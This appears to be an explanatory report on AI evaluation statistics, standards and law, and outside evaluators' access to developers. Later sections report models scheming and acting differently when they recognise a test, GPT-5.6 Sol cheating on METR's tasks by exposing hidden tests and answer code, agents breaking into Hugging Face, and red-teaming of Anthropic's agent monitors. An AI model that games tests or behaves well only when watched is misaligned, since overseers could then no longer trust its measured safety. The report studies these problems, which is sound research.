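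Repeating an evaluation can do little to reduce its standard error. Epoch AI ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond 16 times, producing 3,168 answers, and reported a score of 55% with a standard error of 3 points. A single run would have had a standard error of about 3.5 points. Treating all 3,168 answers as independent would have given a misleading standard error of 0.9 points. Inspect avoids this mistake by default because it averages the answers to each question before calculating the error.

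Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. At zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeated runs agree, but the remaining uncertainty can grow and the score itself can shift. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from one-third to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. Its average score is 67% at normal temperature but 75% at zero, where it always picks its likelier answer. The EleutherAI harness sets the temperature to zero by default, so testers who accept the default make this choice, perhaps without noticing.

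Testers can measure one model's lead over another more precisely by comparing their answers question by question. Suppose one model answers 190 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly and another answers 185, a lead of 2.5 points. Calculated from the totals alone, the 95% margin of error is 4.4 points, so the lead could easily be luck. But if the weaker model missed the same eight questions as the stronger one plus five more, Miller's paired method gives a margin of only 2.2 points, and the lead looks statistically significant.

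### The small-sample objection

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept that evaluations need error bars but object to how most people calculate them. The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. They argue that this approximation fails on small benchmarks, where it usually makes the uncertainty look too small.

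They tested this on simulated evaluations, for which they knew the model's true ability. They generated 80,000 datasets with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and checked how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The clustered formula also fell short on small datasets, as did bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results.

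The failure is easiest to see in extreme results. If a model fails all ten attempts at a dangerous task, the usual formula gives a success rate of 0% with no margin of error, even though ten failures don't prove that the model could never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contains the true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, in this case 0% to about 28%.

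The same problem affects results on AISI's simulated cyberattack, which Claude Opus 5 completed in eight of ten attempts. The usual interval runs from 55% to an impossible 105%, while the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, particularly for grouped questions and comparisons between models. In the simplest version, the tester starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S successes in N attempts, the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, which gives the updated probabilities. Critics of Bayesian methods object that the starting assumption is arbitrary. When the team reran their simulations with models that tended to do well or badly, their method generally remained at least as accurate as the usual one.

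Bowyer and colleagues' objection makes little practical difference to a single score on GPQA-Diamond. With 190 correct answers, the usual interval is 93.2% to 98.7% and the Wilson interval is 92.2% to 97.9%. The objection matters more in the paired comparison, where the two models differed on only five questions. If the models were equally good, all five would favour the same model one time in 16. The lead is therefore not significant at the customary threshold of one in 20, although it is significant under the usual paired formula. Bowyer and colleagues set no minimum number of questions for the usual method, because a safe number depends on the test.

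### What Inspect took up

Inspect already calculated the simple standard error correctly when Miller wrote his paper in November 2024. The UK AI Security Institute added clustered standard errors to Inspect on February 14, 2025, according to the institute's *CHANGELOG.md*. The evidence that Miller's paper prompted this is moderate. The change matches his recommendation and came three months later, but the changelog entry doesn't credit him and the method was already common in the social sciences.

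By November 2026, Inspect also offered the Wilson interval. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* recommends it for right-or-wrong scores and small samples, as Bowyer and colleagues do. The evidence that their paper influenced this is weaker, because the formula dates from 1927 and AISI's statisticians could have chosen it without reading the paper.

Neither change is on by default. Most Inspect scorers report accuracy and the simple standard error, so users have to request the clustered version or a Wilson interval. To use clustering, they also have to decide how to group the tasks. For instance, the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and a model may do better on some projects than on others. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) addresses the related problem of planning how many sources a test needs.

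Inspect's documentation also suggests checking whether two models' intervals overlap, which is a weaker method than Miller's paired comparison because it ignores how the models did on each question. Other tools offer different estimates. NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator, for example, calculates a bootstrap interval from 10,000 resamples, the same number that Bowyer and colleagues used when they found bootstrapping unreliable on small datasets. Two testers who get identical answers from a model can publish different error bars because they chose different software.

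### Who uses Inspect

Several independent evaluators use Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then retired its own framework. Apollo said Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build, including secure spaces for running agents. Apollo now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. In the same announcement, a METR employee calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. METR has built its own platform on top of Inspect and contributes to Inspect's code. Other government institutions also use Inspect, according to AISI, and so does Epoch AI.

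AISI does not name any frontier developer as a user of Inspect. A search found no statement from Anthropic or Google DeepMind that they use it, though some websites list both as users. Inspect can run tests on both companies' models, but that is not evidence that the companies run it. Miller's praise for Inspect's error calculation shows that someone at Anthropic had examined the tool, but not that Anthropic uses it for the scores in its system cards.

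An improvement to Inspect can still reach a system card indirectly, even if the developer doesn't change its own tests, because AISI uses Inspect for many of its frontier evaluations and Anthropic has published AISI's findings.

### What a shared tool cannot change

If a frontier developer did adopt Inspect, it could still choose its own settings. The UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* tells contributors to Inspect's library of ready-made tests to provide defaults but let users replace the dataset, solver, scorer, metrics and grading model. Epoch AI has used some of this flexibility, modifying the library's version of GPQA-Diamond and writing its own version of FrontierMath. Evaluators can therefore adapt a test to a new model, but two organisations using Inspect can also test the same model differently.

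Developers' internal tools are mostly closed, so outsiders often can't tell which settings produced a score. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% for the same version. The gap is more than three of Epoch AI's standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Epoch AI suspected different settings but couldn't identify them, because those who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature. Developers' scores on this test generally match independent runs, so this case was an exception.

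Developers also change their methods from one model to the next. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that Anthropic switched between averaging five and ten trials on GPQA for recent Claude models. On the AIME mathematics test, OpenAI scored o1 on the most common of 64 answers to each question, but o3 on the most common of eight. Averaging more trials only makes the score more precise, whereas taking the most common of more answers can raise it.

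Developers also don't consistently publish the uncertainty that their software could calculate. The main results tables for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra lack error bars, as did the last results table in simple-evals. In the simple-evals table, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% on GPQA and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 65.0%. A single run at that level on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

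Readers can estimate the simple standard error from a score and the number of questions. For the clustered and paired versions, they need the result for every question. Epoch AI publishes these results for many of its own runs, but developers rarely publish theirs.

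## Working through standards and law

Inspect lets evaluators calculate better error bars, but nothing obliges a developer to publish them. Standards bodies and legislators can make such practices expected or legally required. They usually begin with a comment period or a group of experts, then write a draft and a final text. Companies follow the final text voluntarily or because a law or contract requires it. The last step is to produce evidence that they comply.

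| Instrument | Who could shape it | What it asks of evaluations | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Anyone, by email until March 31, 2026 | Choose, run and report automated benchmarks carefully | No, and it is still a draft |
| NIST AI 800-3 | NIST, which takes comments by email | State which kind of accuracy a score estimates | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Close to 1,000 participants, over several drafts | Valid, reproducible tests and usually outside evaluators | Only signatories, but the AI Act stands behind it |
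| California law | Anyone who could persuade lawmakers | Publish risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York law | The same | Largely what California asks | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Illinois law | The same | Undergo a yearly independent audit | Yes, with audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | The White House and six companies | Have an outsider check the safety controls | No |

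### NIST's draft on benchmarks

CAISI, the institute within NIST that tests frontier models, released the first draft of AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and organisations that deploy AI. The draft's three parts cover choosing benchmarks that suit an evaluation's purpose, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

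Much of the draft addresses objections that outside critics had already made. According to a summary in DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), the draft stresses external validity, meaning that results on a test should match how the model behaves in real use. It recommends putting unique sequences called canary strings in test files so that evaluators can later check whether a model saw the files in training. It also calls for evaluators to record settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, which developers often leave out.

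Anyone could comment on NIST's draft guidance, and NIST asked in particular about errors, missing practices, and which practices were established or only emerging. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability* presents its researchers' findings on AI agents and argues that accuracy is necessary but not enough, and that evaluators should treat reliability as an objective in its own right. It points out that NIST's own risk framework makes "valid and reliable" the base for every other quality of trustworthy AI. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups supported the work and asked NIST to expand it.

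Outsiders will struggle to tell whether such comments affected a final text, because CAISI did not plan to publish them. If the final version covers reliability, that will be decent evidence that the Princeton letter had influence, since its request was specific. But a developer may have asked for the same thing, or for the opposite, in an unpublished email.

Developers also gave input before the public did. NIST reports that in December 2025 CAISI brought the international network of institutes and industry representatives together in San Diego to discuss best practices for automated evaluations. NIST also says the draft reflects CAISI's experience working with leading American AI organisations, so some of it may describe what developers were already doing.

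Adan and colleagues distinguish setting the rules of an evaluation from contributing tasks or data within someone else's rules. They examined three joint testing exercises by the international network. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model. People who comment on a NIST draft have even less authority, since they can propose wording but NIST decides whether to use it.

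A search in December 2026 found no final version of AI 800-2, eight months after comments closed. Any final version may have a different number, because a September executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and NIST's newest reports on the subject are in the SP 2400 series.

In July, the international network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), referred readers to the draft and to a protocol from METR, an outside evaluator, for more detail on testing agents. METR's method has thus become an international reference, although this doesn't show that any developer has changed a test.

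CAISI had promised guidance on other kinds of evaluation, and in November it released a draft on uplift, the extra help an AI system gives people with a task. Critics who think benchmark scores are a poor measure of practical usefulness can comment until February 22, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

An expert group can be faster than a public comment period. On October 16, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a task group in NIST's consortium gave feedback on them. The article also mentions a workshop in May, so NIST was working on the subject before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

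*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, concerns how to run a test safely rather than whether its result is right. It asks organisations to monitor agents for unexpected activity, keep evidence, and confirm that containment works before they resume. It also asks them to notify the government and share information publicly. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the preparations also include assessing risk before an evaluation starts and using independent auditors.

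### Two kinds of accuracy

NIST published AI 800-3, on statistical models for evaluation, in February 2026. NIST's *New Report* explains that AI 800-3 separates two things a single score can mean: benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

The two estimates are often about the same, but their uncertainty can differ greatly. Suppose two models each score 50% on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions. The first has an even chance of answering each question correctly, while the second always gets the same half right. If we repeated the test with the same questions, the first model's score would vary with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, and the second model's score wouldn't change. On 198 new questions, however, the second model might get more or fewer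 right, so both models have a standard error of 3.6 points for generalized accuracy.

NIST found a milder version of this contrast in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments. The models answered each question more consistently in the table task, but their performance varied more from question to question.

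NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, a developer could correctly say that its model beat a rival's on GPQA-Diamond, but the result would not support a claim that the model is better at graduate-level science.

The report also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, if p is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, then:

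log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The evaluator treats question difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions and estimates them together with the models' abilities. This approach is related to the item response curves that Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys. NIST likewise suggests that unusual difficulty estimates can point to problematic questions.

NIST tested the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to ordinary averages but had narrower intervals. That precision depends on assumptions about the questions, so an evaluator who doesn't check those assumptions could be more confident than the data justify. NIST leaves the choice to evaluators because it sees "no one-size-fits-all formula", and asks them to make clear which accuracy they mean.

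### How voluntary guidance becomes a duty

NIST cannot force companies to follow either document, but the government can write NIST's guidance into its contracts. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal contractors now have to implement.

In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, began working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on testing AI models before agencies use them. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, CAISI will help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and the two plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. A critic who persuades CAISI could therefore influence how models are tested for every developer that wants to sell to federal agencies.

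Buyers may also want tests for other reasons. GSA's draft contract language would let the government evaluate a supplier's AI for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Neither the partnership nor the draft clause by itself makes AI 800-2 a condition of sale.

International standards are another way to give guidance more weight. ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, work through national members, so an outside critic usually needs a place on a national committee. NIST has tried to open an earlier stage of the process to outsiders with a "zero draft" on AI testing that is meant to fit with ISO/IEC standards. It promised to consider comments on the outline when writing the first draft if they arrived by September 12, 2025, and to consider later comments only for subsequent versions.

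Narrower groups can write more specific rules. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, builds shared benchmarks, including one for safety. STREAM, which researchers published in 2025, lists what a developer should report about its chemical and biological evaluations. Both are voluntary. STREAM more directly addresses the critics' complaint about incomplete reporting, because anyone can compare a system card with its list.

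### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. It leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in several rounds with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The final version appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance with the law in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

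The safety chapter turns three of the critics' demands into commitments. Evaluations should have internal validity, meaning that flaws in the method don't explain the result. They should have external validity, meaning that the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. They should also be reproducible, meaning that someone else with the same data, code and conditions would get a consistent result.

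Signatories also agree to use qualified independent evaluators. They are exempt if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for a suitable evaluator and found none. Because of the second exception, a shortage of evaluators would weaken the commitment.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand information and access to a model, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other instrument in the table gives officials comparable power to repeat a developer's tests.

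Outside critics will find it hard to see how well companies comply. Signatories send their detailed reports on each model to the Commission's AI Office, while the public gets a summary at most. A developer could improve the external validity of its tests because the AI Office objected to them, and a critic who had made the same objection might never learn of the change.

### State laws and the White House accord

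California's law relies on disclosure. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer has to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company may state that none did. It also has to publish a framework for managing these risks and can be fined for not following it. This gives critics some leverage, since a developer that promises a particular test in its framework takes on a legal duty to run it. New York's law largely follows California's.

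Illinois goes further with its yearly audits, but these don't begin until 2028, so its law offers no evidence yet about whether audits change how developers test. Congress might also add federal rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

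OpenAI and five other companies voluntarily signed the one-page White House accord of September 29. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The outsider assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, which is a narrower task than judging whether the company's evaluations are valid.

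The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which leaves critics without a formal place in the discussion. Critics may have a better chance of being heard by the "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced on October 4. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force will consult consumers, public interest groups and companies, among others, and report within 120 days.

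The accord has at least helped OpenAI justify bringing in embedded evaluators. This is weak evidence that any particular critic influenced OpenAI, because many people had asked for outside evaluation.

### Following the demand for error bars

The demand that developers report uncertainty is easy to trace because readers can check whether a results table includes it. Miller raised the demand in a November 2024 paper, and Bowyer and colleagues and Bean and colleagues repeated it in separate papers in 2025. It reached an official text in February 2026, when NIST published AI 800-3.

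The link between these papers and NIST is weak to moderate. NIST's idea of generalized accuracy is close to Miller's argument, and the timing is consistent with influence. But NIST's announcement credits no critic, and its statisticians were already working on AI measurement. The mixed models they recommend are also well established in other sciences.

After that, the evidence of influence is weak. The main results tables for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out about six months after AI 800-3, still lack error bars. Anthropic gives standard errors for two benchmarks elsewhere in its card, but these are poor evidence of NIST's influence because Miller, who works at Anthropic, published his advice more than a year before NIST did.

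NIST's guidance may be too recent to have had much effect, and AI 800-2, which covers reporting more directly, isn't final. Even if it were, developers would be free to ignore it. Only a contract, a regulator or an auditor could require them to report uncertainty.

### Auditing frontier developers

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed frontier AI auditing, which they define as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have secure access to non-public information, such as staff interviews, training processes and the inner workings of models.

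The proposal has four levels of assurance, which indicate how much readers can trust an audit. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI in general. The second level, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access and covers risks across the organisation. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

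Several parts of the proposal respond directly to critiques of evaluations:

- Auditors could choose their own metrics and would not have to accept the company's.
- They would have to protect construct validity and keep companies from tuning their models to the audit.
- Their findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after a major change to the model.
- Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

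Brundage and colleagues call for three measures to protect auditors' independence: disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want an official body to audit the auditors. The accord, as Business Standard describes it, specifies only that there should be an outside auditor or evaluator.

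Some of the proposal's contributors have an interest in its success, because a legal requirement for audits would create demand for their employers' work. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which OpenAI has since chosen as assessors, and of UL Solutions, a commercial testing company. Their experience also makes them well placed to know what access an auditor needs.

A simpler standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for a single independent evaluation. Adan and colleagues list them as sufficient access to the model, adequate computing power and time, control over the analysis, and openness about methods. They object that the standard assumes the evaluator already has access. It can show that an evaluation was not independent, but it doesn't help a critic to whom the developer never gave access.

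### The risk of fixing a method too early

Any rule that names a testing method can stay in force after the method is outdated. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after five months. If a regulator had required the benchmark during those months, developers might still have to report scores on it. AI 800-2 has been a draft for twice as long as OpenAI's recommendation lasted.

Statistical methods can also become outdated. A rule based only on Miller's paper might have required the usual error bars, which Bowyer and colleagues later found unreliable on small benchmarks. Limits on computing carry a different risk. DCOD mentions a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for testing an agent, which would help evaluators compare models fairly but could easily cause a test to miss dangerous abilities. The UK institute gave Claude Opus 5 about 200 times that budget in its simulated cyberattacks,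 although the two budgets may count tokens differently.

Developers and others in the industry have an interest in flexible rules, but these examples support their case. Hugging Face's *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) praised NIST for avoiding prescriptive methods in a field that changes quickly. NIST has continued in that direction with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which presents a four-stage process for organisations to design assessments that suit their own goals.

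When developers choose their own goals, tests and measures, they can hardly fail to comply with the process, even if the scores they publish are misleading. Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could likewise become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry.

Regulators can avoid part of this dilemma by specifying what developers must report without prescribing how they test. A rule could require developers to disclose the benchmark's version, the harness, the number of attempts, the uncertainty and how they calculated it. Those requirements would have applied equally well to SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and the repaired version. They would let a critic find the fault in a bad test without the developer's help, though they would not make the test valid. Rules about validity are harder to write this way, because someone has to judge whether a test resembles real use. The European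 code leaves that judgement to the developer first and the AI Office second, and from 2028 Illinois's auditors may have to make it too.

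## Working with developers' staff

Critics who want to judge whether a test resembles real use need evidence that developers mostly keep private, such as a model's hidden reasoning and records of what it does inside the company. They can get some of this evidence by working with the developer's staff, without waiting for a law. In return, the developer usually gains some say over what they examine or publish. Brundage and colleagues note that one-off contracts, which the public rarely sees, set most of these terms.

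| Arrangement | What the critic gains | What it costs | Signs of a compromised result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authored paper | Training runs, hidden reasoning and staff who already know the findings | A partner with a stake in the result | Nothing in the paper reflects badly on the developer's model or method |
| Commissioned evaluation | Payment and a client who asked for the answer | Dependence on the next contract | Undisclosed fees, or a conclusion quoted without the full report |
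| Early access with a right to publish | An unreleased model, and attention before launch | Confidentiality and review before publication | Unexplained redactions, or silence about one model in a series |
| Evaluators inside the company | Internal systems, records and conversations with staff | Limits on scope, and on work for rivals | Questions the evaluator asked to study but never did |
| A job at the developer | The fullest access and a voice in decisions | Independence and the freedom to speak alone | Public criticism stops after the move |

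These signs are reasons to look more closely, not proof. An evaluator may skip a model because it was busy, for example.

Financial ties to developers differ even among evaluators that do similar work. METR can afford to refuse payment because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Accenture, by contrast, accepts payment from Anthropic. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, according to a press report cited in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It now works inside OpenAI as one of the company's assessors.

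### A joint study of scheming

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, published a study of how to train models not to scheme. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI did most of the training, while Apollo led the evaluations and analysis. They taught versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about rules against secret deception before acting. They then counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

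Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. But the models also became more likely to recognise a test, a tendency known as evaluation awareness.

The researchers measured the models' awareness of being tested by searching their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for remarks about being tested. Souly and colleagues call this unprompted awareness, as opposed to prompted awareness, where the tester asks the model to tell tests from real use. In one experimental training run, the rate of unprompted awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Training against scheming was one cause, but awareness also rose during ordinary training to make models more capable.

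To find out whether awareness affected behaviour, the team edited the reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and rarer when they added such remarks.

A rough calculation suggests that greater awareness of being tested could explain only a small part of o3's improvement. If o3 mentioned a test in 2% of runs before the training and never acted covertly in those runs, its rate of covert action in the other runs was about 13.3%. If mentions then rose to 20.6% and nothing else changed, the overall rate would fall only to 10.5%. For awareness alone to lower the rate to 0.4%, o3 would have had to recognise the test in 97% of runs.

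However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of such recognition in a model's internal activity on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to the research. Counts of test recognition based on written reasoning are therefore probably too low.

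OpenAI found that the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2% in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use. It warns against comparing this directly with the other results because the method was different, but it names evaluation awareness as one possible reason for the smaller improvement.

Vishwarupe and colleagues express the problem as a difference between two rates:

ED = P_T − P_D

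P_T is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like conditions, P_D is how often it occurs in conditions like real use, and ED is the "evaluation differential". Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims it schemes no more than 10% of the time in real use. If ED is −20 points, it schemes 25% of the time in real use, so the claim is false even though the model passed the test.

An evaluator needs examples of real use to see this difference, because repeating the same tests cannot reveal it. The developer usually holds those examples, but the UK institute used its own staff's coding sessions instead.

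Apollo could not have done its part of the study without OpenAI's cooperation, because OpenAI normally hides the models' full reasoning. OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to that reasoning during the project. There is little sign that working together softened the findings, since OpenAI warned in its own announcement that the models' awareness of being tested may explain part of the improvement.

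### How evaluation awareness reached system cards

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its contributions to developers' system cards since August 2024. The early entries cover models' general knowledge of themselves. The first entry on a model reasoning about evaluations is from August 7, 2025, when Apollo found that GPT-5 "regularly reasons about the purpose of evaluations". Apollo reported strong evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and in May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet seen. The list covers only Apollo's work, so the subject may have appeared earlier in another system card.

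The GPT-5 card came out six weeks before the joint study, but OpenAI and Apollo had done the study's main experiments before GPT-5, so the study could have influenced the card. Apollo is strongly linked to the published findings for these three models because it ran the tests.

It is harder to show that outsiders changed what developers themselves measure. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but its main objection was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, and it recommended a deeper investigation. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the system card for the next model, Opus 4.7, reported that the model voiced awareness of being evaluated in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Reporting this figure fits METR's recommendation,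 but it is weak evidence of METR's influence because Anthropic had known of the problem since at least Sonnet 4.5. By July, Anthropic was publishing the UK institute's awareness results under the institute's name.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can keep working.

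METR runs a model on more than 100 software tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

P is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. As in item response theory, σ is the logistic function. When t equals h, P is 50%.

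METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its release. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. On its standard harness, METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested before. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

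| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as success has such a large effect because it changes results on the longest tasks, which determine where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks, so its horizon is eight hours. If counting cheating as success raises the eight-hour figure to 70%, a curve through the two points doesn't fall to 50% until about 210 hours. The 20-point change multiplies the horizon by about 26 and puts the estimate far beyond any task in the test. Leaving out the cheating didn't solve the problem, because METR then had no data for several long tasks.

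The lowest figure puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The 270-hour figure is almost seven working weeks. Which scoring rule is better depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants the work done properly should count cheating as failure. But in a safety test, this usual rule can make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

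METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this partly on long-term trends and partly on OpenAI's own results from other benchmarks, which the company had given it.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood that they were checking only for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had attached the same notice to its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

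OpenAI approved a post with all three estimates and an unflattering account of its model's cheating, which counts against the suspicion that it used the review to hide bad news. When a developer reports such a measurement itself, readers should look for the same range and METR's warning, because a system card that gave only the 11.3-hour estimate would be accurate but misleading.

Anthropic now also uses METR's time horizon in its own publications, including its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, as evidence of how fast AI is improving. Adopting an outsider's measure in its reporting doesn't necessarily mean that a developer has changed how it tests its own models.

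### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

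Ten days later Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

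Anthropic gives evaluators one of three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that, as a further safeguard for confidentiality, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. It also lists what Anthropic expects of embedded evaluators, including that they not depend on the company financially or operationally. Anthropic's choice of Accenture, its business partner, is hard to reconcile with that expectation.

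METR has since published reviews of two sections of the August risk report, on October 20 and November 5. These don't show what the new access adds, because METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year by then. METR had also worked inside the company before getting this access. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

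### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, announced on November 16, are narrower than Anthropic's with METR.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a broader second assessment still to be agreed |
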